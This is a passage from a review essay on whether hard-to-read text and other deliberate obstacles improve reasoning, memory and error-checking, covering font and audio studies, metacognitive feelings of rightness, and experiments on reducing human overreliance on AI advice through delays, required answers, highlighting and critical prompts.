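The loss of motivation might matter more outside a laboratory. The Heidelberg students had come to take part and had to press a key for each sentence to finish. Someone reading at home, or a paid reviewer with many documents to read, can skim or stop.

### Poor sound and speakers who stumble

Testimony is usually spoken, and a bad recording or an unfamiliar accent can make it hard to follow, much as a bad font makes text hard to read. Seven of the recall results that Xie and colleagues pooled, covering 555 people, came from spoken material. Listeners remembered slightly less when the speech was harder to follow (*d* = −0.16), but the interval runs from −0.38 to 0.06, so there may be no effect.

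In one of the experiments in that group, published in 2013, people watched a video of someone explaining a scientific idea either fluently or hesitantly. Viewers of the hesitant speaker predicted that they would remember less, but the two groups remembered about the same amount. So a polished delivery can leave an audience overconfident about what it has learned.

### Doubting a text and examining it

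Difficulty also affects whether people believe what they read. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed in colours that were easy or hard to read on a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true about as often as chance. The colour was unrelated to whether a statement was true, so readers apparently took ease of reading as a sign of truth.

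Poor sound seems to have a similar effect. Eryn Newman and Schwarz reported in 2018 that people who heard a scientist's conference talk or radio interview in low-quality audio thought less of the research and the researcher than people who heard the same words clearly. In 2021, prompted by the spread of court hearings by video, Elena Bild and colleagues extended this to witnesses. When the audio was poor, listeners found the witness less credible, remembered the key facts less well and gave the evidence less weight. Schwarz was an author of all three studies, so replications by unconnected teams would be useful.

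It is tempting to see this as a benefit, because a reader who believes less is harder to fool. But believing less is different from judging better. Suppose a reader sees 80 true statements and 20 false ones. In clear print she accepts 80 percent of the true ones and 40 percent of the false ones, which gives her 64 + 12 = 76 correct judgements out of 100. Now consider two things that bad print might do:

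| Reader | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear print | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 76 |
| Bad print, doubts everything more | 48 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 64 |
| Bad print, examines more closely | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |

The doubting reader and the examining reader both accept half as many false statements as before, so an experiment that used only false statements would give the same result for both. But the doubting reader also rejects 16 more true statements than before, and is no better at telling true from false. Psychologists would say that her criterion, the point at which she is willing to say yes, has changed, while her sensitivity, measured by *d′*, has stayed the same and only the examining reader's has improved.

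Doubt helps only when much of the material is false, just as the script font helped with the Moses question but not the Switzerland one. With 20 true statements and 80 false ones, the doubting reader would judge 76 correctly and the reader of clear print 64.

The same distinction applies to memory. In *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* (Cui and Liu, 2022), 66 students studied words in Arial and Sans Forgetica, then picked them out from a mixture of old and new words. They recognised 78 percent of the studied words in Sans Forgetica and 75 percent in Arial, but their *d′* was about the same for both fonts. They also seemed slightly readier to call any word in Sans Forgetica "old", whether or not they had studied it, so difficulty doesn't always make people more cautious. In a second experiment *d′* was higher when the test words appeared in Sans Forgetica,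 but Cui and Liu still concluded that the font plays a limited role at best.

The studies of sound quality used identical content in both versions and measured how people rated it, so they cannot separate criterion (how readily people believe what they hear) from sensitivity (how well they tell strong content from weak). Their results suggest that poor sound made people more doubtful rather than more careful. Closer examination of a witness's account would be expected to improve memory of it, but Bild's listeners remembered less when the sound was poor.

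Proofreading is a more direct test, because the reader's task is to find what is wrong with a text. Cui and Liu describe an experiment by Cushing and Bodner in which people looked for mistakes while reading in Sans Forgetica, reading silently in an ordinary font, or reading aloud. The hard-to-read font made them worse at finding typing errors and no better at finding errors of grammar or word choice, which readers can detect only by following the meaning.

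## What survives: the feeling that an answer is right

Test scores show that hard-to-read print rarely helps, but not which step of the 2007 explanation is wrong. In that explanation, readers find the print difficult, think the problem itself is hard, trust their first answer less, check it for longer and so answer better. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately by asking people how sure they felt, timing them and measuring their pupil size.

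### Where the chain breaks

Readers certainly notice the print, since those in the largest CRT experiment rated the poor font much harder to read than the clear one.

The evidence that readers blame the problem comes mainly from the 2007 team. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues, 2013) explains that the team asked separate groups how confident they felt. Some did a task that involved no reasoning, and others saw the reasoning problems but were told not to solve them. These participants expected to be less confident when the material was hard to process. Poor print may therefore make a problem look harder, at least before anyone has tried it.

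For the theory to hold, a hard-to-read font must also make people doubt an answer they have already thought of. Thompson and colleagues had people give a quick answer and rate how right it felt in two experiments, and take the CRT and rate their confidence in their final answers in two others. The font did not lower either rating. With about 75 people at the Technion and 164 at the University of Saskatchewan, the CRT experiments could detect a fall in confidence of about a third of a standard deviation but might have missed a smaller one. A fall that small could hardly have caused the gain in scores of 0.71 standard deviations reported in the 2007 experiment.

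So the third step in the chain seems to fail. Someone can look at three problems in faint grey italics, expect to struggle, and then feel quite sure of "10 cents" as soon as it comes to mind.

People did take slightly longer over the poor print. Meyer and colleagues pooled four experiments that timed about 5,500 people on the CRT. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very slow people, was 50 seconds with clear print and 53 with poor print. In a sample this large, the difference is hard to attribute to chance (*p* = .003), but it comes to about one second per problem. The difference also came entirely from the people with the highest scores on Raven's matrices, and Meyer and colleagues wrote that they were unsure how to interpret this.

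Pupils widen when people make a mental effort. In a 2014 undergraduate thesis at Georgia Southern University, Juan Guevara Pinto varied the font of the CRT and found no effect on pupil size, which Meyer and colleagues count as evidence that hard-to-read fonts don't make people think harder. The evidence is modest because Georgia Southern students solved very few of the problems, so many may have made little effort with either font. Pupils also narrow in brighter light, and pale type makes a screen slightly brighter, which could hide a small widening.

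### What the extra seconds were for

The simplest explanation for the extra three seconds is slower reading. The three problems contain about 90 words, so the delay is roughly 0.03 seconds a word. That is between the delays that slight and heavy blur caused in the 2025 word experiments, so it is plausible for awkward but legible type.

Some results suggest that slower reading doesn't fully explain why people took longer with poor print. Slower reading should delay everyone, but only the most able people took longer. Thompson and colleagues found longer response times with poor print in three of the four experiments where they measured them, and in their syllogism experiments the difference remained after they allowed for reading time. The font didn't affect people's speed when they had to answer as fast as they could, but it slowed them when they had time to reconsider. This is probably the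 best evidence for the 2007 theory from any font experiment, because it suggests that poor print does make some people think a little longer.

However, the extra thinking did not lead people to change their answers more often. In the pooled data, the most able people were the ones who took longer, but this did not raise their scores. Thompson and colleagues suggest that poor print makes people vaguely uneasy, enough to keep them thinking, and that most of them use the time to justify the answer they already have. Meyer and colleagues made the same suggestion but noted that it doesn't explain the pupil result, since defending an answer also takes effort. They added that some people may have wondered why the font was so odd.

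Hard-to-read fonts might also make people concentrate harder without making them doubt anything. In *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?*, Ball, Threadgold and colleagues (2018) gave people word puzzles in Arial or in Haettenschweiler. People saw three words, such as "dress", "dial" and "flower", and had to find one word that goes with all of them ("sun"). The 64 people in the analysis worked on one set of puzzles in silence and on another while trying to ignore a story playing in their headphones.

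In silence the font made no difference (*p* = .96). With the story playing, people reading Haettenschweiler solved more puzzles than people reading Arial, but the difference was barely significant (*p* = .05). The font's effect was not significantly larger with the story than without it (*p* = .09). In a second experiment, offering a reward for good performance also protected people from the distraction. If the effect is real, hard-to-read type might help someone reading in a noisy office, but it wouldn't make them more likely to question an answer.

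### How easily the answer comes

Valerie Thompson, who led the 2013 replications, had already proposed a different cue that makes people think again. In her 2010 talk *INSTINCT VS REASON*, she described an intuition as having two parts, the answer itself and a judgement of how right it feels. In her account, a strong feeling of rightness lets people move on, and a weak one prompts them to reconsider. In later work, she argued that this feeling depends largely on answer fluency, so "10 cents" feels right because it comes to mind at once.

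To test this, researchers need to get a person's first answer before they reconsider it. Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook did so in 2011 with the two-response method. People see a problem, give the first answer that comes to mind as fast as they can, and rate how right it feels. Then they see the problem again, with as much time as they like, and give a final answer. The researchers record how long the first answer took, how long the person spent rethinking, and whether the answer changed.

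Stewart and colleagues used this method with 40 students, who each judged 48 syllogisms and rated their first answers from 1 to 7. The ratings predicted what the students did next:

| | Students kept their first answer | Students changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average feeling of rightness | 5.35 | 3.86 |
| Average time spent rethinking | 11.4 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

Each student spent less time rethinking the answers that felt more right, with a correlation of −0.44. Squaring the correlation gives a rough measure of its strength, and by that measure the feeling accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rethinking time. Faster first answers also felt more right, but this correlation was much weaker, at −0.17, or about 3 percent of the variation. The speed of an answer is therefore one cue among several, at least for syllogisms. Speed was measured by the time taken to start moving a mouse,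 which is a crude measure of how easily an answer came.

Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley had argued that ease of reading contributes to answer fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind, so a hard-to-read font should make the answer itself feel harder to produce. In 2013, Thompson and colleagues compared the two kinds of ease directly and found that first answers came equally fast in both fonts. Answers that came easily felt more right, but hard-to-read print did not make answers feel less right. The font also did not change how much answer fluency affected rethinking or the feeling of rightness.

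Other experiments changed how easily an answer came to mind. *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness* (Wang and Thompson, 2019) describes one from the 2013 paper that used the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. If the rule is "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other", many people choose the cards showing A and 3 because the rule names them. (They should turn over the A and any card with a different number.) When this shortcut was available, people answered faster, felt more right about their answers, spent less time rethinking them, and changed them less often.

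*Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017), a review of how people monitor their own reasoning, cites an experiment in which people judged whether a proposed solution to an anagram, an equation or a word puzzle was correct. Only the timing of the solution varied. People accepted solutions more often when they appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than when they appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds, whether or not the solutions were right. An extra tenth of a second, too short for any reasoning, made an answer less convincing. However, the experimenters supplied the solutions, and the effect may be different for answers people think of themselves.

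Delays after an answer has come to mind seem to have no effect on how right it feels or how long people rethink it. On half of the trials, Stewart and colleagues slowed the computer mouse so that giving the first answer took about three seconds longer. The average feeling of rightness was 5.12 at normal speed and 5.10 with the slow mouse, and rethinking time was 11.9 seconds with both. People seem to judge how easily they thought of the answer, and making the reply harder to give doesn't change that.

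Wang and Thompson tried to change how right an answer felt without making the problems easier or harder. Participants judged syllogisms and then answered a question containing an arbitrary number, such as whether their chance of solving the problem again was higher or lower than 10 percent (or, in the high version, 90 percent). High numbers raised the average feeling of rightness from 81.6 to 83.8 out of 100, but people were no less likely to say they wanted another try. More complicated syllogisms, which took about two seconds longer, lowered the feeling from 84.9 to 80.5 and raised the share of problems people wanted to retry from 18 to 23 percent.

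Wang and Thompson infer that the ease of answering, not the rating people give, drives the decision to think again. But the numbers changed the feeling that an answer is right only half as much as the complicated syllogisms did. If that feeling alone mattered, the numbers should have changed the wish to retry by about two or three percentage points, which an experiment with 64 people could easily miss.

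In the same experiment, among the 41 people whose reading times the computer recorded, answers felt more right on problems a person read quickly than on problems the same person read slowly (86.0 against 81.1). This seems to favour the 2007 theory, but every problem was in the same clear type, so the slow reading came from the syllogisms themselves. People may take slow reading as a sign of difficulty when the content causes it but not when the font does, which would make sense if they can usually tell the two causes apart.

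A feeling based on ease can also be wrong. In an example from Ackerman and Thompson, people judge pronounceable anagrams such as HIWEN to be easier than unpronounceable ones such as HNWEI, but the pronounceable ones are harder to solve.

### When two answers compete

Answer fluency explains why people stop thinking better than it explains why they start. *What makes us think?* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2015) proposes that people think further when a problem brings two different answers to mind and they notice the conflict. In its main example, the task is to judge whether Paul, picked at random from a study of 995 nurses and 5 doctors, is more likely to be a nurse or a doctor. Paul is 34, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb, is well spoken and interested in politics, and invests a lot of time in his career.

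The person is almost certainly a nurse, because base rates matter here as they did for Tom W. There are 199 nurses for every doctor, so "doctor" would be the better answer only if the description were more than 199 times as likely to fit a doctor as a nurse.

In the model's first stage, quick intuitions produce the possible answers. The posh suburb suggests "doctor" immediately, and the lopsided numbers suggest "nurse" a moment later. Both answers can be intuitive because large, simple numbers like these need no calculation.

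In the second stage, a person may notice that the answers conflict. If they don't, they go straight to "doctor" and check it only superficially.

A person who notices the conflict thinks harder in the third stage, in one of two ways. They may rationalise, looking for reasons to keep the first answer, such as that few nurses could afford that house. Or they may set "doctor" aside and properly consider "nurse", which the researchers call decoupling.

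To see which path people take, researchers compare the problem with a version that has 5 nurses and 995 doctors. Everything in that version points to "doctor", so it gives a baseline for how long people take when there is no conflict to resolve.

| Path | Answer | Time compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the conflict | Doctor | About the same |
| Notices it and defends the first answer | Doctor | Longer |
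| Notices it and overrides the first answer | Nurse | Longer |

Earlier studies had found that people who answer "doctor" to problems like this take longer than on the baseline version, which suggests that many of them notice the conflict and then dismiss it. A 2008 brain-imaging study also found more activity in a region associated with detecting conflict, even when people chose the stereotype.

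Pennycook and colleagues ran four experiments with a faster version of the task, which replaced the description with a single word such as "kind" and used groups such as nannies and politicians. In the first, 62 students answered 132 such questions, half with a conflict. The experiments supported two predictions of the model: people sometimes miss the conflict, and noticing it and overriding the first answer are separate sources of extra thinking. Another team, using a different problem, found that 44 percent of people were at least as confident in a biased answer to a conflict problem as in their answer to a problem without one, which also suggests that many people miss the conflict.

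The model fits the font results well. Grey type doesn't give people a second answer to compare with the first, so there is no conflict to notice. People took longer but didn't change their answers more often, which resembles the middle row of the table. This is an inference from timing, though, and the response time would be the same whether someone spent three seconds defending "10 cents" or staring at the page.

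Mata and Almeida (2014), in *Using metacognitive cues to infer others’ thinking*, gave 81 online workers problems like those in the CRT and asked after each one whether they had considered another answer. Depending on the problem, 52 to 78 percent of those who solved a problem with a lure said they had, compared with 0 to 25 percent of those who got it wrong. The other answer that solvers had considered was usually the lure. People who got one such problem right and another wrong also reported considering alternatives more on the one they got right.

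This suggests that most people who answer "10 cents" never think of another answer, although they might detect a conflict that they can't report. Between a fifth and a half of the people who answered correctly also reported no other answer, so some of them may have thought of the correct answer first.

### Judgements before, during and after

Ackerman and Thompson combine these findings in a framework they call meta-reasoning. They compare a person's monitoring of their own reasoning to a thermostat, which measures the temperature and turns the heating on or off. People make several such judgements while working on a problem, and each can affect what they do next:

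| When | Judgement | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | Whether the problem looks solvable | Whether to try, ask for help or give up |
| After the first answer | How right it feels | Whether to think again |
| While thinking | How good the current answer seems | Whether to go on or try another approach |
| At the end | How likely the final answer is to be correct | Whether to give it, or say "don't know" |
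| After giving up | Whether the problem was solvable at all | Whether to seek help |

The framework helps reconcile the 2007 confidence results with the later ones. The people who expected to be less confident had not solved anything, so they were making something like the judgement in the top row. Thompson and colleagues found no effect of the font on either the feeling of rightness or final confidence. Similarly, people in the memory experiments predicted that they would remember less of the hard-to-read text, but their memory of it was no worse.

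Ackerman and Thompson also distinguish several reasons why someone might not reconsider a wrong answer on the CRT. The answer may feel so right that checking seems pointless, it may feel doubtful but good enough, or the person may not care enough about being right to spend time checking. A warning signal could help in the first case, but it might change little in the others, where people already have doubts or don't mind being wrong.

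Even when doubt keeps people thinking, it does not always lead to better answers. In experiments where people rated their confidence every few seconds, they held out for a confident answer at first but became more willing to accept one they were less sure of as time passed. Some gave final answers that they thought had only a 20 percent chance of being right, even though they could have said "I don't know". Ackerman calls this the diminishing criterion model. A long response time can therefore be a sign that someone has lowered their standards.

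### How much rethinking achieves

Much of the evidence that the feeling of rightness affects how long people reconsider an answer is correlational, as Ackerman and Thompson acknowledge. The answer to a hard syllogism may feel doubtful and take longer to reconsider without the feeling causing the delay. Experiments that changed how easy it was to answer are stronger evidence, but some of them also changed the problem. Syllogisms that are harder to answer are also harder to check, so people might have good reason to want another try at them, regardless of how right their first answer felt.

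A more practical objection is that the feeling of rightness predicts whether people think longer, but thinking longer often leaves the answer no better. In the syllogism experiment by Stewart and colleagues, with the mouse at normal speed, students got 62.7 percent of their first answers right and 63.1 percent of their final ones. They changed about 15 percent of their answers. Each question had only two possible answers, so every change either corrected an answer or spoiled one, and students must have corrected about 7.5 of every 100 answers and spoiled about 7.1.

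The slow-mouse trials look better, with scores rising from 56.7 to 60.8 percent, but they started lower and ended no higher than the others. Students also spent less time rethinking as the session went on, an average of 13.7 seconds in the first half and 10.0 in the second, and the share of answers they changed fell from 20 to 13 percent.

In studies using the two-response method, people often keep their first answer, so when the final answer is right, it was usually right from the start. Ackerman and Thompson call this one of the method's most surprising findings. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018) suggests that right first answers are part of the reason able people reason well. When logic or statistics conflicted with belief, the more able people were better at judging by logic than by belief, even with a short deadline. Their advantage therefore comes partly from better first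 answers and not only from more checking, so a prompt to reconsider can add less.

The method may underestimate what rethinking achieves, though, because some people check their thinking before they give their "first" answer, and the second stage doesn't capture that. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, a comparison of experimental techniques, people had five seconds to give their first answer. Only about a quarter of them managed it, and the typical first answer took eight or nine seconds. Many researchers enforce stricter deadlines or give people a second task to keep them from deliberating.

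Lowering people's confidence also isn't enough by itself to help them spot their mistakes. Ackerman and Thompson describe a study in which training students to solve difficult syllogisms made them less overconfident but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A font that made readers doubt themselves wouldn't help them do this either, unless they mainly doubted their wrong answers.

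## Delays, required reasons and highlighted doubts in work with AI, 2021 to 2026

AI transcription tools make mistakes, and people who use the text often miss them. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *How behavioral science can improve the return on AI investments*, De Cremer, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) advised companies to add friction, meaning deliberate obstacles that make users pause, wherever it improves scrutiny. Their example was a transcription tool that displays text in a harder-to-read font, which they said helps people find and correct errors. Collins objected to this passage in November 2025.

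Collins followed the link behind this claim to a 2009 review by Alter and Oppenheimer, which contains nothing about difficult fonts improving accuracy or helping people correct errors. The claim comes from the 2007 experiments, which the review cites and whose font results did not replicate. The objection is fair, but the failed replications used puzzles, and checking a transcript is a different task. The advice could still be right for reasons unrelated to those puzzles.

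### Faint text and copying slips

The best case for the advice comes from typing. In *Increasing Accuracy by Decreasing Presentation Quality in Transcription Tasks*, Soboczenski, Cairns and Cox (2013) were concerned about nurses who copy patient records or key doses into infusion pumps. In their first experiment, 20 people, mostly students, had 15 minutes to copy up to 26 sentences from news websites. Half saw the sentences in black and half in grey. The experimenters disabled the backspace key so nobody could correct mistakes. People with black text averaged 830 errors, and people with grey text averaged 360 (*p* = .04). The grey-text group also typed slightly faster, so slowing down does not explain their accuracy.

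In the other experiment, 30 people spent five minutes copying random numbers into an on-screen keypad modelled on a real pump. Each of three groups of ten saw the numbers in a different shade:

| Colour of the numbers | Numbers entered | Wrong entries | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 849 | 28 | 3.3% |
| Light grey | 796 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Very light grey | 746 | 4 | 0.5% |

Only the difference between black and the faintest grey was statistically significant. If that difference is real, it matters, because a wrong number on a pump can kill someone.

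The size of these effects is doubtful. The sentences had between 95 and 161 characters, so 830 errors means people got roughly one character in four wrong. Ordinary typing slips would produce far fewer errors, so some people probably skipped words or whole stretches of text. Scores were also four times as spread out in the black-text group as in the grey-text group, so a few careless typists could account for much of the gap. In the number experiment, the group with the faintest digits entered 12 percent fewer numbers than the group with black digits. That difference was not significant either, but ten people per group are too few to rule out that the faint-digit group was more accurate because it was slower.

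Soboczenski and colleagues had also run a pilot of the number task with 53 computer science students, more people than in either experiment. Students made more errors with black digits, but the difference was not significant. The researchers decided that the pilot's grey had been too faint to read comfortably and used darker shades afterwards. They warned that the benefit might wear off as people get used to the faint text, which a nurse would see on every shift, and that frustrated users might put in less effort or give up.

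Even if faint text does prevent copying slips, the finding doesn't transfer easily to an AI transcript. In the typing experiments, the text on the screen was correct, and the errors came from participants misremembering or mistyping it. Soboczenski and colleagues suggest that faint text might make people look at the original more carefully, remember it better or press the keys more deliberately, none of which requires judging what the text says. In an AI transcript, the text on the screen may itself be wrong. If the tool transcribed "fifty" as "fifteen", the word looks normal in any font, and the reader can catch the mistake only by playing the recording or by knowing that fifteen makes no sense there. Proofreading is closer to this task, and Sans Forgetica did not help Cushing and Bodner's proofreaders.

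A false argument is even less like a copying slip, because every word in it may be spelled and copied correctly. The fault may be an untrue premise, a step that doesn't follow, or a fact the writer left out. To find it, a reader has to supply something that isn't on the page, and close attention to the letters doesn't help with that.

### Thinking before the advice arrives

Designers can also add an obstacle to the decision process instead of making the text harder to read. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and enforced pauses, or have had to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied them to AI advice, and most later work on friction in AI tools builds on its experiment.

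Buçinca and colleagues were trying to reduce overreliance, which is accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong. The usual remedy, having the AI explain its advice so that users could spot bad reasoning, hadn't helped much. The researchers thought this was because reading every explanation critically is hard work, so people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and follow it. An explanation may even improve that impression just by being there.

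Their 199 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, looked at pictures of meals. For each meal they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something low in carbohydrate that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions with reasons, and it misidentified the ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some participants had no AI. Others saw the suggestion at once, either with an explanation alone or with a note when the AI was unsure. The rest met one of three obstacles:

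- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
- They gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds, while a message said that the AI was processing the image, before the suggestion appeared.

Each person worked under two of the conditions, with 12 scored questions in each. The table groups the two versions without an obstacle together and the three versions with an obstacle together.

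| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice behind an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the ingredient and its best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The obstacles reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 64 to 48 percent. This was a real improvement, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost to wrong advice. People who had no AI found the right ingredient on those same questions 49 percent of the time, and wrong advice shown immediately lowered that by 41 percentage points. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which could easily be chance. The three obstacles did about equally well, but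 with around 45 people in each condition, the experiment was too small to rank them.

Accuracy over all the questions did not improve. People did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages in the table imply that people given correct advice found the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 67 percent if it was behind an obstacle. The obstacles apparently made people less inclined to follow good advice as well as bad. The five-point loss is a rough estimate and might be partly chance, but taken at face value it means that obstacles like these improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that was wrong one time in ten, they would lower accuracy by two or three points.

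People also rated the versions with obstacles as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 5). They trusted the AI a little less and were a little less keen to use it often, but those two differences could have been due to chance. The clearer pattern was that the people who liked and trusted the system most did worst on the questions where it was wrong. A company that chose the design users said they preferred would tend to pick the one that misled them most.

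Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to compare the benefits for people who enjoy effortful thinking and those who enjoy it less. Among those who enjoy it, the obstacles raised the share of fully correct answers on wrong-advice questions from 2 to 11 percent. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not statistically significant. The two groups gained almost equally on the easier measure of finding the ingredient, from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent respectively. The obstacles seem to have made both groups look at the plate again, but mostly those who enjoy thinking went on to work out the best replacement.

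The benefit doesn't appear everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Predicting violence is harder than identifying the rice on a plate of food, which is easy once you look. The paper also describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A delay doesn't make checking easier, so it probably helps most where people could already have found the answer with a moment's thought.

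### Waiting, explaining and training compared

People in Buçinca's experiment who had to wait for the AI could use the time to form their own view. A wait might work less well for someone who already has an answer in mind. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Ozan Isler and Onurcan Yilmaz compared eight ways of making people reflect and several ways of making them rely on intuition. Their 3,667 online participants, about 200 per condition, answered five questions without AI: the three CRT problems in multiple-choice form, a syllogism about roses, and a question about probability. Isler and Yilmaz left out hard-to-read fonts because the method had clearly failed to replicate.

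People who received no treatment or did an unrelated writing task averaged 2.24 correct answers out of five. The table compares the main techniques with this average and shows how long a typical participant took.

| Technique | Time on the five questions | Time on the whole study | More correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 93 s | 458 s | – |
| Forced wait of 10 s per question | 100 s | 466 s | No |
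| Forced wait of 20 s per question | 139 s | 500 s | No |
| 20 pence per correct answer | 105 s | 478 s | Slightly |
| Written reason for each answer | 389 s | 760 s | Slightly |
| Short training on common errors | 113 s | 569 s | Yes |
| Long training on common errors | 127 s | 800 s | Yes, the most |

The failure of the ten-second wait isn't surprising, since people with no treatment already took about 19 seconds per question and the minimum hardly affected them. The 20-second wait is more informative. It made people spend about 50% longer on the questions, with an on-screen message telling them to consider their answers carefully, but they did no better. Extra time doesn't necessarily lead someone to reconsider a wrong answer, such as that the ball costs 10 cents.

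Writing a reason for each answer helped by less than 0.2 standard deviations, which here is less than a third of a question, and took more than four times as long. It was the only technique that reduced careless errors, in which people choose an answer that is neither correct nor tempting. Paying for correct answers had a similarly small effect and added almost no time. Neither effect is very secure, because each technique differed significantly from only one of the two control groups when the researchers compared it with each group separately.

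Training worked best. Participants answered three questions that each illustrated a common mistake, such as ignoring base rates, and learned the correct answers. In the long version they also read an explanation of each mistake and wrote four sentences about what they had learned. Every test question then came with a reminder to pause and reconsider. This gives people a reason to doubt their first answer and some idea of what to look for, much as an instruction to reflect did for the verbal riddles. But the test came within minutes and used similar puzzles, so the result doesn't show whether someone trained this way would notice a flaw in a legal argument a month later.

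When Isler and Yilmaz used the two-response method, people's final answers were better than their rushed first ones but no better than those of people who answered only once. This held even when people had to write a reason the second time. Requiring a first answer therefore seems to achieve little when people only reconsider the same question. It can be useful when advice follows, because people can compare the advice with their own answer.

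### Marking the doubtful passages

A font makes the whole text equally hard to read and gives the reader no idea where the errors are. Highlighting can point to them. Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, describes an experiment by the MIT researcher Renée Gosline and the consulting firm Accenture. Participants used AI to write two executive summaries of company profiles. A tool marked the AI's text in up to three ways:

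- Purple marked words that matched the user's prompt, internal databases or public information.
- Orange marked statements that might be untrue.
- Blue marked things that the user had put in the prompt and the AI had left out.

One group saw all three kinds of highlighting, another saw two, and a third saw plain text. The researchers timed people's work and counted the inaccuracies and omissions they found. They concluded that two kinds of highlighting gave the best balance, because people in that group checked the text more carefully and caught mistakes without losing much time. Stackpole gives no error counts or times, so it is hard to tell how large the benefit was or how much worse the results were with the third colour.

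Calling this friction is a little misleading, because the colours interrupt reading but also make checking easier by showing people where to look. That fits the finding that explanations help when they make an answer easy to verify. The benefit depends on how accurate the highlighter is. If the tool marks most errors in orange but misses a few, users may check the unmarked text less carefully and miss errors they would have caught without the highlighting. An experiment could measure this by planting some errors that the tool doesn't mark.

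Users who had benefited from the highlighting were no more likely to say it had made them more accurate. Gosline took this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to spot AI errors.

### Questions and criticisms attached to AI output

Newer AI systems often write a plan before they carry out a request, and users are supposed to check it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short questions about the plan make people check the result more carefully. The AI produced a plan and a draft for writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, and 214 people took part. Before judging whether the draft was ready to use, one group had to identify assumptions hidden in the plan, another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth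 did neither.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Adding the what-if question brought no further benefit and may have done harm, though users thought it was the more helpful question. The assumptions question may have worked better because a false assumption is usually a reason to reject a plan, while imagining a different plan does little to show whether this one is sound.

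In *It makes you think*, by Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), 24 participants used AI to draw up shortlists, for example of job applicants. The AI suggested factors for ranking the candidates, and for half of the participants each factor came with a "provocation" of one or two sentences about its risks, biases or limits. The researchers found that provocations can prompt critical thinking. People's responses depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew about it, whether they could act on the criticism, and how responsible they felt for the outcome. The study can't show that provocations led people to choose better candidates, because a shortlist has no correct answer and the study was mainly about people's experience of the tool.

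In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues asked 98 people to judge 40 claims as true or false and say how sure they were. People could then ask for advice, which came in eight styles. One simply gave the key piece of evidence. Another built up to the conclusion step by step, for instance by explaining that the Great Wall of China had to withstand only swords and spears, so its builders had no need for reinforced concrete. Several styles were meant to make people doubt or reflect. For the claim that Phil Knight created ASICS, the Socratic advice included the fact that he co-founded Nike and a question about how Nike and ASICS were connected. A style meant to trigger distrust mixed the evidence with nonsense, such as the statement that noble gases maintain their "high-class stature".

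Accuracy rose from 56 percent before advice to 72 percent after it. The results for four of the styles show how little the extra effort contributed:

| Style of advice | Change in accuracy | Time compared with plain evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain evidence | Large gain | – |
| Step-by-step explanation | +22 points | 12 s longer |
| Evidence mixed with nonsense | +18 points | Not reported as different |
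| Socratic questions | No reliable gain | 18 s longer |

People spent the extra 18 seconds on the Socratic questions without benefit. When they revised their answers after a question, they moved towards the wrong answer almost as often as towards the right one. They also lost trust in that adviser, even though its advice was leading them to the truth, and changed their minds less often than with any other style. The question about Nike points in the right direction, but only someone who knows that Nike and ASICS are rival companies can use it. To everyone else it sounds evasive.

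The nonsense style may have succeeded because spotting an unreliable adviser makes people examine the claim more closely, as Sabouri and colleagues suggest. But the advice still contained the evidence, so people may have ignored the jokes and used the facts. Because 26 of the 40 claims were false, someone who answered "false" every time would have scored 65 percent, well above the participants' accuracy before advice. A style that made people more suspicious of everything would therefore have looked helpful. Each style also appeared with its own five claims, so some differences between styles may come from the claims. Sabouri and colleagues call their study exploratory because it had few claims per style and they wrote most of the advice by hand.

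People became more confident after every style of advice, including those that did not make them more accurate. Their preferences were again a poor guide to accuracy, because their favourite style, which surrounded the evidence with loosely related facts, did not reliably improve it. Many said they disliked being asked questions and wanted short, direct answers.

### Obstacles inside the chat window

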